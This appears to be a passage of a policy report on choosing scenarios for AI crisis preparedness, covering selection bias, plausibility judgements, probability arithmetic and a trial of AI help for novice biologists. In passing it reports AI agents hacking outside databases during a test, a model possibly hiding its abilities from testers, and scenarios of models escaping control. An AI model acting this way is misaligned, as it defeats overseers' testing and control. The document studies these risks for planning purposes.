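The choice of scenario largely determines what people ask for in an exercise. Participants facing a pandemic put biological surveillance first, while those facing a cyberattack wanted to know who was behind it. Running the virus scenario ten times with 119 people gives good evidence of what such people want in that crisis, but very little evidence of what they would want in any other. In the invented set of five scenarios, better surveillance for new viruses would help in only one.

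The RAND reports and the AI matrix also use "no-regret" in different senses. Participants in Robot Insurgency called an option no-regret if it made sense whoever was behind the attack, for example strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure or isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the matrix, a no-regret capability has to help in many crises. Isolating data centres could make sense whoever was behind an attack but be of little use in most other crises.

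Exercises reveal problems that a matrix would probably miss. Raters have read the whole scenario and know that an AI system is to blame, while participants in an exercise have to decide before they know this. Raters also assume that a government acting in good faith will use a capability once it knows it should. In the European exercises, the state had backed and funded the developer of the dangerous model, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and bearing the economic cost. A government in that position may hesitate to shut down a model even if it has the legal power to do so. The raters' assumption is even weaker when officials are themselves concentrating power.

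But an exercise produces a list of requests that nobody has scored for side effects or compared with possible substitutes. Nobody knows how to meet some of these requests. In Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to understand a rogue AI system's motives so that they could communicate with it. A request like this identifies a subject for research, but a government can't yet set a preparedness target for it.

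The two methods also differ in how much time they take. Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes to assess one capability in one scenario. Assessing all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios twice would take 910 hours of expert time, about as much as participants would spend in 38 two-hour exercises with 12 people each. Unlike filling in a spreadsheet, the exercises would also give officials some practice at working together, but running the same scenario 38 times would be a poor use of those hours.

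If a government can do only one of these things, a small matrix with varied scenarios is the safer way to decide what to build, because it is less likely to commit the whole budget to one kind of crisis. After that, one or two exercises would be far more useful than another round of ratings. The exercises should use scenarios in which the top-ranked capabilities are supposed to be decisive, and include the people who would have to act in a real crisis. For the escaped model, that means calling 16 computing companies on a Sunday night to find out how many have someone on duty with the authority to cut off a paying customer.

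## How selection skews the set

Even an exact, affordable preparedness target that has been tested in an exercise can prepare a country for the wrong crisis if planners choose scenarios for reasons that have little to do with how likely or harmful they are. Some of the skew comes from choices described earlier, since defining the scope excludes some harms and including near-copies of a scenario gives it extra weight. The rest comes from how people pick among the remaining candidates.

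### Twelve terrorist attacks out of 15

Mengesha and colleagues use the US National Planning Scenarios as their example of a skewed set. They write that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism and that this tilted the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats.

The official *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) contains 15 scenarios. Twelve are attacks: four chemical, four biological, one with a nuclear bomb, one with a radiological device, one with conventional explosives and one cyberattack. The other three are an earthquake, a hurricane and pandemic influenza.

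The effect on the capabilities was smaller than the count suggests. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, examined a draft of the list in July 2005, when it had 36 capabilities. It found that 30 applied to all kinds of emergency and six to terrorism alone. Five of those six were about preventing attacks, for example by sharing intelligence, and did not apply to hurricanes because hurricanes can't be prevented. The sixth was protecting critical infrastructure. DHS described this only as a defence against attack, although GAO pointed out that many of the tasks also reduce damage from storms and earthquakes. DHS officials estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks were the same in every scenario.

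The tilt was probably stronger in the quantities than in the list of names. DHS based its number of dispensing sites on an anthrax attack, for instance, and a city planning for influenza would have needed a different number. The tilt was stronger still in the funding, where the two largest grant programmes for local emergency services focused mostly on terrorism, while officials in the states wanted equipment they could also use in more common emergencies. The scenarios didn't cause the tilt in funding, because the Homeland Security Act of 2002 had already required DHS to put special emphasis on terrorism. According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), DHS agreed to shift its focus to all hazards only in 2005, after local emergency services complained.

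The attacks of September 2001 were still fresh in officials' minds, which may help to explain both the law and the list. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call *availability*. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people listen to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and others had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of 99 people asked whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, most people thought that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

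These experiments show that the habit exists, but they don't establish that it produced the American list. Officials instead told GAO that they had left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because emergency services already had plenty of experience and data to plan with, while terrorism was much more uncertain. Choosing scenarios this way is sensible for finding missing capabilities but a poor basis for dividing a budget. GAO warned that DHS had no clear way to set investment priorities from scenarios chosen without regard to probability.

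Recent events may have skewed a set if it would have looked very different a few years earlier. Before 2001, federal help with preparedness went mainly to disasters such as floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, and those hazards were no rarer by 2005. Mengesha and colleagues propose declaring the axes before collecting any scenarios, so that a recent event can fill only its own cells. Experts then have to spend time on crises that nobody is currently worried about, and officials have to defend that time to people who are worried about something else. A recent event can still influence the choice of axes.

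### One kind of pandemic

Before COVID-19, British planning for human infectious disease was skewed towards influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the national risk assessments consistently contained just two scenarios for this kind of disease, and only the influenza scenario was on the scale of a pandemic.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
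|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In 2019, the influenza scenario was therefore 4,100 times as deadly as the other one, and planners had no scenario between the two. They assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic.

The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about the response. In the 2019 assessment, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control an emerging disease, so a small tracing service would be enough. For influenza, they left out the effect of any countermeasures. Each assumption was defensible for its own scenario, and only someone who read the two together would see that neither called for nationwide contact tracing. The inquiry found that planners had paid too little attention to the testing, tracing and isolation that a new disease might require.

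The planners chose influenza partly because experts throughout the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and the inquiry agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible Cabinet Office unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that no government can plan for everything, and that her unit did not realistically have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. The inquiry rejected several witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused outbreaks in the previous two decades. The inquiry's criticism is convincing because, even without predicting COVID-19, planners could have asked what would happen if a disease other than influenza spread as widely.

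A 2010 review of the response to swine flu had also warned officials that people might read a "reasonable worst case" as a prediction. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendation, according to its *About this module*, is to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the government's method and, in its 2023 report *Building resilience*, recommends using several scenarios but acknowledges that good ones can require large amounts of data and expert time. It adds that readers may take the scenarios they are given for the only likely futures, so three scenarios can mislead in much the same way as one.

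Planners can write fewer scenarios by changing one feature at a time. Suppose three features of a disease determine the response: how it spreads, whether people without symptoms pass it on, and whether a treatment exists. If each feature has two possible values, covering every combination takes eight scenarios, while the original plus three single changes takes four. From the version with symptomless spread, planners would have learned that officials could not find infected people by looking for symptoms and would need mass testing. The right features are easier to choose after the event, but planners can at least look for a feature that all their scenarios share and that nobody chose deliberately. In a set of AI crises, that feature might be a model that its developer can switch off.

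### Harms that are already on record

The smaller British scenario shows the risk of relying on available data. Health officials based it entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Their expert committee had called a similar event likely but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. By using SARS as its only model, the department implied that a disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. A single outbreak is weak evidence of how bad the next might be, though the figure of 200 deaths looked well supported because it came from a real one.

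The amount of available data skewed American and British officials' choices in different ways. The Americans left out floods because they had so much data on them, while the British chose scenarios close to SARS because they had so little data on anything worse. Planners should therefore record whether data influenced each decision to include or drop a scenario, and not assume that the bias always favours familiar events.

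Scenario sets for AI usually skew towards harms that have already happened, because records are short. Suppose a certain kind of AI accident has a 10% chance of happening each year. There is a 73% chance that three years of records include no such accident (0.9³). A planner who keeps only scenarios with a precedent would probably drop it, although it is more likely than not to happen within the next seven years.

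The forward method of Wisakanto and colleagues depends less on the past, because analysts start from the model rather than well-known attacks. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, analysts ask what harm could follow if the model is good at something, and what harm could follow if it is bad at it. The second question matters because people who study attacks tend to think about what a powerful model could do and may forget what a weak one could get wrong.

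A simpler remedy is to reserve places for scenarios without a precedent. The Royal Academy of Engineering reports that the consultancy KPMG did something similar for an insurer worried about cyberattacks. KPMG used mathematical models for predictable threats, brainstorming for logical threats that had not yet happened, and an analysis of impact and response for severe threats that nobody could predict. An AI planner could reserve a third of the set for each kind of threat. However, the academy warns that readers may find scenarios without data unrealistic, and a finance ministry may well refuse to pay for a response to one.

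### The worst story in each cell

Severe scenarios are often chosen deliberately. The American planning process aims for a minimum number of "credible, high-consequence scenarios", according to a description from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Mengesha and colleagues keep the most severe scenario when several fit the same cell of their grid.

This rule makes a cell's severity depend partly on how much people have written about it. Suppose one in five published AI scenarios ends in human extinction. A cell with one candidate then has a 20% chance of ending up with an extinction scenario, while a cell with four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). The second cell looks more dangerous only because more scenarios have been written for it.

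Seven of the 28 scenarios in the pilot are existential. If the unrated cyber class has eight scenarios, those seven are about a third of the scenarios with a severity rating. Extreme scenarios are therefore a minority of the set, but they make up a much larger share of it than they would of any list of likely AI crises.

Extreme scenarios can also change how people think about the response. British planners used an influenza scenario in which up to 820,000 people died, and they concentrated on coping with the deaths instead of preventing them. John Edmunds, a professor who models infectious disease, told the inquiry that this happened because the scenario described a largely unmitigated pandemic. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, said it was a failure of "doctrine" to assume that nobody could reduce the harm. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed,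 but thought a government also needs a plan for when everything else fails.

Planners can check whether the set is skewed toward extreme scenarios by asking if the recommended measures would still make sense in a crisis a tenth as bad. If most would not, the set needs milder scenarios. Adding a milder, more common scenario to each of the 28 occupied cells would double the number of assessments from 1,820 to 3,640, and few teams could complete that many. Planners could instead assess only the six highest-ranked capabilities against the 28 new scenarios. This would add 168 assessments and show whether those capabilities' high ranking depends on extreme scenarios.

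### Who writes the list

People also choose scenarios that fit their own jobs and knowledge. According to GAO, the working group that helped develop the American scenarios consisted of federal officials, including some from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice. State and local representatives reviewed the scenarios. When GAO interviewed state and local officials, some questioned the plausibility of the scenarios and the number of terrorist attacks among them.

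People with different jobs wanted different priorities, which is modest evidence that membership matters. But the two groups did agree on some things. Twelve of the local departments that GAO interviewed named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for.

The AI pilot had a much smaller team of four people. They collected the source material, built the scenario set and then rated the capabilities, so any blind spot in their choice of scenarios would probably affect the ratings too. They disclosed this overlap, which is normal for a pilot. A government using the method should still have one group choose the scenarios and another rate the capabilities.

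Developers also have a financial interest in which scenarios are chosen. Under a rule like Meta's, a model that contributes to any one scenario gets a high rating, so a developer gains by leaving out a scenario to which its models might contribute and loses almost nothing by including one to which they can't. It is much harder to show that developers act on this incentive. The best evidence is the history of OpenAI's persuasion category in Future of Being Human. OpenAI removed the category and brought it back once new laws applied, which is equally consistent with companies listing only what they have to and with OpenAI's own explanation that persuasion was unsuited to its framework. Public documents record a company's decisions but not its managers' discussions, so they can't settle the question. Maynard's comparison of four companies' documents also has an awkward connection to one of them,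 because he developed it from a draft by Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. He then spent three days rewriting it without the model.

Neglect may explain more omissions than self-interest does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company that never made a full list has the same gap in its testing as one that left scenarios out deliberately.

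Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing companies. If firms that sell persuasive products drop persuasion while other firms keep it, self-interest is the more likely reason. If firms drop whatever is hard to measure, whether or not they profit from it, the difficulty of measurement is the more likely reason.

Outsiders can help without knowing the motive. Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic* reports that the COVID-19 inquiry called for expertise from outside government to challenge "groupthink". The Royal Academy of Engineering suggests an independent red team for the same purpose. A red team is most useful if it can see the rejected scenarios and the reasons for rejecting them, because a reader can't easily notice what is missing from a finished list. Such a review takes specialists' time and may require a developer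 or security agency to share information it would prefer to keep secret.

### A check against five worlds

Planners can also look for skew by testing their scenarios against a set that someone else developed. Mengesha and colleagues did this with the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

| World | Progress in AI by 2030 | Harm and disruption |
|---|---|---|
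| Slow Burn | Slows | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | International standards keep most systems secure |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Many people lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | Misaligned systems pose severe risks |

The paper scores each of 29 scenarios (one more than it counts elsewhere) in each world, giving 1 if the scenario could happen there as written, 0.5 if only a weaker version could, and 0 if it could not happen. Every scenario fitted at least two worlds, but only 14% fitted Slow Burn, the one world that ruled out most of the set. The paper doesn't explain how it counts half scores, so the 14% could mean that four scenarios fitted as written or that eight fitted in a weaker form.

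The set depends heavily on conditions that may not arise. If Britain is in Slow Burn in 2030, most of these scenarios will be little help to its government in deciding what to prepare for. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but only Slow Burn excludes most of the scenarios. The set therefore seems to depend on weak security and wide use of AI at least as much as on rapid progress.

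The 14% is less damaging than it looks, however, because a set of catastrophes was almost bound to fit Slow Burn badly. The Government Office for Science defined Slow Burn partly as a world in which security measures contain most harms. The office did not estimate the likelihood of any of its worlds, so the 14% does not indicate how likely Slow Burn is either.

Mengesha and colleagues' conclusion that the capabilities they derived are "no-regret" under the government's own view of the future is weaker than it looks, because a scenario that fits two of the five worlds may be impossible in the other three. The test also can't detect missing scenarios, since a set of 29 near-identical cyberattacks would pass if one of them did. The five worlds were themselves selected from a larger set. When the government office made the original set in 2023, it started with 32 combinations, removed the implausible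 ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative.

The authors call their coding a first pass, and they could easily extend it by ranking the capabilities again using only the scenarios that fit Slow Burn. If coordination still came first, a government could fund it without deciding which world it expected. If the ranking changed, officials would know that their priorities depended on expecting faster progress or weaker security.

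### Why an incomplete total is a minimum

Every scenario that planners leave out also affects their estimate of total risk. If the scenarios do not overlap, the total is a simple sum:

total expected harm = expected harm of the modelled scenarios + expected harm of the omitted scenarios

Expected harm cannot be negative, so the total for the modelled scenarios is a lower bound on the true total. This holds only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high and planners have not counted the same harm twice.

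The five scenarios used earlier to illustrate weights had a combined expected harm of $1.61 billion a year, of which loss of control contributed $1 billion. Suppose the government has set a limit of $1 billion a year. A team that included all five scenarios would report that the risk was too high, but a team that never thought of loss of control would report $610 million and declare the risk acceptable. Adding scenarios can only raise the total, so an incomplete set can show that the risk exceeds the limit but not that it is below it. A developer that has made every identified risk acceptable may therefore still exceed the limit because of scenarios it hasn't identified.

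Comparing two measures requires less information than estimating total risk. Suppose measure A prevents $200 million more harm than measure B in the modelled scenarios, and the omitted scenarios would add $500 million of expected harm. If each measure would prevent between 10% and 20% of the omitted harm, they differ by at most $50 million there, so A is still the right choice even though the estimate of total risk is $500 million too low.

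The comparison fails if the omitted scenarios favour one measure. In the weighting example, leaving out loss of control would change the choice from the team that disconnects computers to the vaccine reserve, because only the team helps with loss of control. Skew makes this more likely because it tends to remove scenarios of the same kind together. A set with no accidents will undervalue every measure that mainly helps with accidents, whereas a set of the same size that is missing a few scenarios at random can still rank measures fairly well.

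### Auditing the make-up of a set

A short audit can catch much of this skew before anyone derives a target. The quickest step, counting the scenarios by class, actor and speed, takes about an hour. The table shows these counts for the 15 American scenarios, with a rough judgement of how fast each would develop.

| Counted by | Result |
|---|---|
| Source of harm | 5 disease or contamination, 4 chemical, 2 nuclear or radiological, 2 natural disasters, 1 explosive, 1 cyber |
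| Actor | 12 terrorists, 3 no one |
| Speed | 9 strike suddenly, 5 spread over days or weeks, 1 gives days of warning |

The set looks fairly varied when its scenarios are counted by source of harm. Counting them by actor shows the imbalance, and also that none begins with a human mistake. An empty category is not always an error, but it needs an explanation. The American planners, for example, left out industrial and transport accidents on purpose and gave their reasons. Planners should check a set against categories they did not use to build it, because a grid with equal numbers of intended and unintended crises will always look balanced when counted by intent.

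Next, planners can remove one scenario at a time and rank the measures again, which takes very little work once the ratings are in a spreadsheet. In the invented set of five AI crises used to compare decision rules, the power to cut off computers ranked above a lead agency under the decisive-only rule only because of the escaped model scenario. Without it, both would score zero. Under the no-regret rule, the agency stays ahead whichever scenario is removed, so that result is much safer to act on.

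Removing one scenario at a time does not reveal a cluster, though. If planners dropped one terrorist attack from the American set, 11 others would still support the same capabilities. Planners should therefore also remove whole groups, such as every scenario with the same actor. GAO's analysis suggests that most of the 36 capabilities would have remained without the 12 attacks, but targets sized for a particular attack, such as the number of dispensing sites, would have needed new figures.

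Having a second team build a set independently is the check that takes the most work. The second set helps to estimate how many scenarios both teams have missed, and it can also be used to test the priorities. The second team should choose its own classes and axes, but it doesn't need to repeat all the ratings. At 15 minutes per rating, assessing ten capabilities against 28 new scenarios would take about 70 hours, compared with 455 hours for all 65 capabilities.

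The ten capabilities should be the first team's five highest-ranked and five chosen at random from the rest. If the first five also rank highest in the second set of scenarios, their priority probably does not depend on who chose the scenarios. If the random five rank just as high, the first team's ranking mostly reflects its choice of scenarios, and the government should find out which scenarios made the difference before spending money.

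## Implausible scenarios and the limits of plausibility tests

A balanced set of scenarios can still include some that could never happen, and a government that prepares for one of them may pay for a capability it will never use. Planners try to prevent this by dropping scenarios that seem implausible, but people judge plausibility badly. A vivid story can make an unlikely event seem likely, and an unfamiliar event can seem impossible when it isn't.

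### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. People usually call it probable if its probability is above 50%. Plausibility is harder to define. Abdelwahed and colleagues follow the planning literature in calling a scenario plausible if it can happen, which hardly distinguishes it from a possible one. Most planners seem to also want a story in which the actors have motives and means and each event follows from earlier ones.

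It is possible that every water company in a country loses its pumps on the same afternoon through unrelated faults, but nobody could write a convincing account of it. The attack on one city's water is plausible but still not probable in any given year, since even with AI the criminals in that example succeed about once in 17 years.

Public warnings often leave it unclear whether they describe what AI could do or what it is likely to do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about a swarm of AI agents running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, he wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". That claim is about what a swarm could do and gives no probability that it will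 happen, so a reader who treats it as a forecast has to assume one.

### Why a detailed story convinces

Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed how easily people break this rule. It described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, outspoken and very bright, and said she had been concerned with social justice as a student. It then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

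Changing the question helped only somewhat. When students had to choose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% still chose the less likely one. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a rating scale. Professional expertise didn't prevent it either. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability, on average 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

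Their experiments on forecasting are closer to scenario planning. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about a flood. That July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events in 1983. Some estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and others the probability of the same outcome with a cause added.

| Outcome in 1983 | Who estimated | Outcome alone | Added cause | With the cause |
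|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The added cause more than tripled the estimate for diplomatic relations but raised the one for oil consumption by about two-thirds. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people asked about oil consumption think of prices anyway. If so, a cause raises estimates most when it is believable and readers would not have thought of it themselves, which is the kind of cause good scenario writers look for.

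A commenter on the LessWrong page *conjunction fallacy* points out that the gap between the two groups' estimates doesn't by itself show whether the detailed estimate was too high or the plain one too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but a single year is too little evidence to distinguish between 0.14% and 0.47%. Forecasters who saw only the plain question may not have thought of Poland, and might have raised their estimates if they had, so a detailed scenario can correct an estimate as well as inflate one.

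Some psychologists also think that people in these experiments take "probable" to mean something closer to "typical", so the mistake is partly about language. The error becomes much rarer when experimenters ask for numbers of people instead of probabilities. Planners could likewise ask experts to imagine 1,000 years like the next one and estimate in how many the harm would happen by any route, and then in how many each scenario leading to it would happen. If an expert gives a scenario a higher number than the harm as a whole, they have to change one of the two numbers.

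Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without new details. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect can reverse when an event is hard to imagine. Imagining that they had an invented disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, but less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

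Most people can picture a dry tap or a hospital full of patients more easily than an AI system copying itself between data centres, so planners comparing scenario classes may underrate loss of control for a reason unrelated to the evidence. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, warns of the opposite error among scenario writers: describing a future in painstaking detail can lead them to overestimate its likelihood.

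### Multiplying the steps

One remedy is to estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the estimates. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Most readers would probably guess a much higher figure, because no single step looks unlikely.

But the steps of an AI-enabled attack are rarely independent. Suppose 70% of criminal groups have an AI model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and the other 30% have one that succeeds 45% of the time. Each step still succeeds 80% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45), but the whole attack now succeeds 46% of the time. In the extreme case, 80% of groups have a model that never fails and the rest have one that always fails. The whole attack then succeeds 80% of the time, which is the maximum because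 a sequence cannot be more likely than its least likely step.

Other routes to the same harm also raise the total. If there are several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × … × (1 − *P*ₙ)

where each *P* is the chance that one whole route succeeds. The table compares one eight-step route with five.

| What determines success | One route | At least one of five routes |
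|---|---|---|
| Every step is independent | 17% | 60% |
| Groups have a better or worse model, as above | 46% | 70% |
| One ability decides everything | 80% | 80% |

A shared cause makes a single route more likely to succeed but makes extra routes less useful, because an attacker who fails at one will probably fail at the others too. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability from scenarios tend to favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A planner who examines one scenario at a time may overestimate the probability of that scenario and still underestimate the overall probability of harm.

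Critics can misuse multiplication too. If they split each of the eight 80% steps in two and give every half an 85% chance, the total falls from 17% to 7%, although the attack hasn't changed. Two equally likely halves of an 80% step should each have a chance of about 89%. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this problem by leaving out steps that an attack could do without and steps that would fail only for a reason already counted. They also ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying those answers is correct even when the steps depend on each other, provided the experts actually answer that question.

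Their risk models still leave out some dependence, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often. They also warn that all their scenarios share a possible source of error. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model hides it, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. They expect the probability of this problem to matter more than any other number in a larger network of risk models. Adding scenarios wouldn't reduce the error, because the new ones would use the same test results.

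### The critics' case

Critics of catastrophic scenarios say that many of them would prove implausible if anyone checked the steps. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues this by comparing AI with earlier environmental scares. Both writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from exaggerated ones. They argue that technologies develop in the real world, not in "frictionless" spreadsheets, and that new risks usually resemble old ones.

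The essay's best example is a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few working warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make enough potent greenhouse gases. The essay's objection is that an AI that could take over factories to make gases could presumably also use them to make more warheads. This is a strong point, because the two scenarios seem to rest on different assumptions about the same ability. It doesn't show that either scenario is impossible. RAND could allow secret factories in both, which would make nuclear extinction more plausible, or in neither.

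Another objection is that people judge scenarios by their severity instead of their likelihood. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that once extinction is a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems acceptable. Its model of good practice is from 1942, when scientists on the American atomic bomb project asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

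The scientists investigated an unlikely story because the outcome would have been so severe, which supports the scenario writers. But the critics are right that severity isn't evidence that an outcome will happen, and the scientists didn't treat it as such. They could check the story with calculations based on well-understood physics. No similar calculation can show that a group of AI agents will stay under control, so the same approach will usually produce a less certain answer for AI.

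Critics are also right that stacking cautious assumptions can exaggerate the harm in a scenario. Suppose an analyst estimates total damage by multiplying four uncertain quantities: the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For each quantity, the analyst uses a high value that is three times the central estimate and has a 10% chance of being too low. The total is then 3⁴ = 81 times the central estimate. If the four errors are independent and lognormal (a typical skewed shape), the chance that the true total is that high is only about 1 in 200. The total with a 10% chance of being too low would be nine times the central estimate, so an analyst who described 81 times as a one-in-ten case would be exaggerating ninefold. That description would be right only if one cause, such as an unexpectedly capable model,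 pushed all four quantities up together.

Amodei's botnet scenario has drawn similar criticism. UDN's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Taiwanese article based on a Guardian review of such claims, reports the views of Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known AI sceptic. Marcus thinks the warning deserves some attention but should be heavily discounted. He and two colleagues think attackers might hit poorly defended websites, but consider a collapse of the internet extremely unlikely.

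The article also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, could break into only small and weakly defended systems without help. A later model may be able to do more, so a judgement of plausibility that depends on what current models can't do needs checking every few months.

### What an unlikely scenario can still show

Filtering scenarios by plausibility tends to remove those without precedent, which in a new field include much of what planners need to consider. Murray and colleagues admit that removing combinations that seemed unrealistic biased their selection towards historically common attacks. Experts had suggested that new actors, such as AI agents, might attack new targets, such as self-driving vehicles, by new means, such as AI worms. Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified because their estimates cover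 only the next 12 months, when such attacks are probably a small part of the risk. That reasoning suits a decision about whether to release a model, but not a law that takes three years to pass, because the law would take effect after the period the estimates cover.

The Breakthrough Journal essay attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents hacked outside databases during a test, to ordinary failures: impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget, a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. It concludes that such episodes reveal little about commercial products with reasonable safeguards. That may be right about the products, but for a planner, these ordinary causes make a similar scenario more plausible, because companies can make the same mistakes again. A reviewer who had rejected the scenario beforehand because no competent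 company would leave out those precautions would have been wrong.

An unlikely scenario can also reveal a useful capability. Suppose a government works through the botnet story and discovers that nobody has the authority to tell internet providers to disconnect hijacked computers. It can then replace the AI swarm with an ordinary criminal botnet and ask whether it would still want that authority. If so, it doesn't need to settle whether the original story was plausible. But if the exercise had led to a request for software to negotiate with the swarm, the case for that software would depend entirely on the doubtful part of the story, and the government should want much better evidence before paying for it.

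The same substitution works less well for evaluation targets. Testing whether agents can coordinate thousands of hijacked computers takes testers away from other work, and the result matters only if such coordination could lead to harm. Developers therefore have more reason than governments to demand a plausible path to harm before they build a test.

UDN reports a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, who considers claims about the probability of extinction unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. That is a fair criticism of a bare percentage, and planners can partly answer it by making a scenario more specific. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* adds nine falsifiable predictions to its two hypothetical scenarios. However, these predictions concern how the first major attack may occur, so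 they may remain untested if no attack happens, and they can't show how likely an attack is.

### Testing one step in a laboratory

Researchers can sometimes test one step of a catastrophe even if nobody can test the whole. Many biological scenarios assume that an AI model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this assumption in the trial whose low success rates surprised forecasters. They randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use AI models as well as the internet. None of the 153 had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

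The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Four people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five without it.

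That result is less decisive than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with these success rates had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. There were some signs of a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

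The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the main result. Still, the evidence conflicts with a scenario in which AI of that generation made beginners ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but not with one that assumes a 1.5-fold increase.

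The trial also showed that some guesses about which obstacles matter were wrong. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of those with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than the researchers expected, and the AI models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The claim that beginners can't learn this work without a teacher and the claim that a model will tell them how would each have been wrong about at least one task.

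The results apply to chat models from mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. None of the models had the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals did not cause the low success rate. The trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, specialised biology software or automated laboratories, and its results do not apply to trained scientists. The participants were mostly undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so the trial may also overstate what a complete beginner could do.

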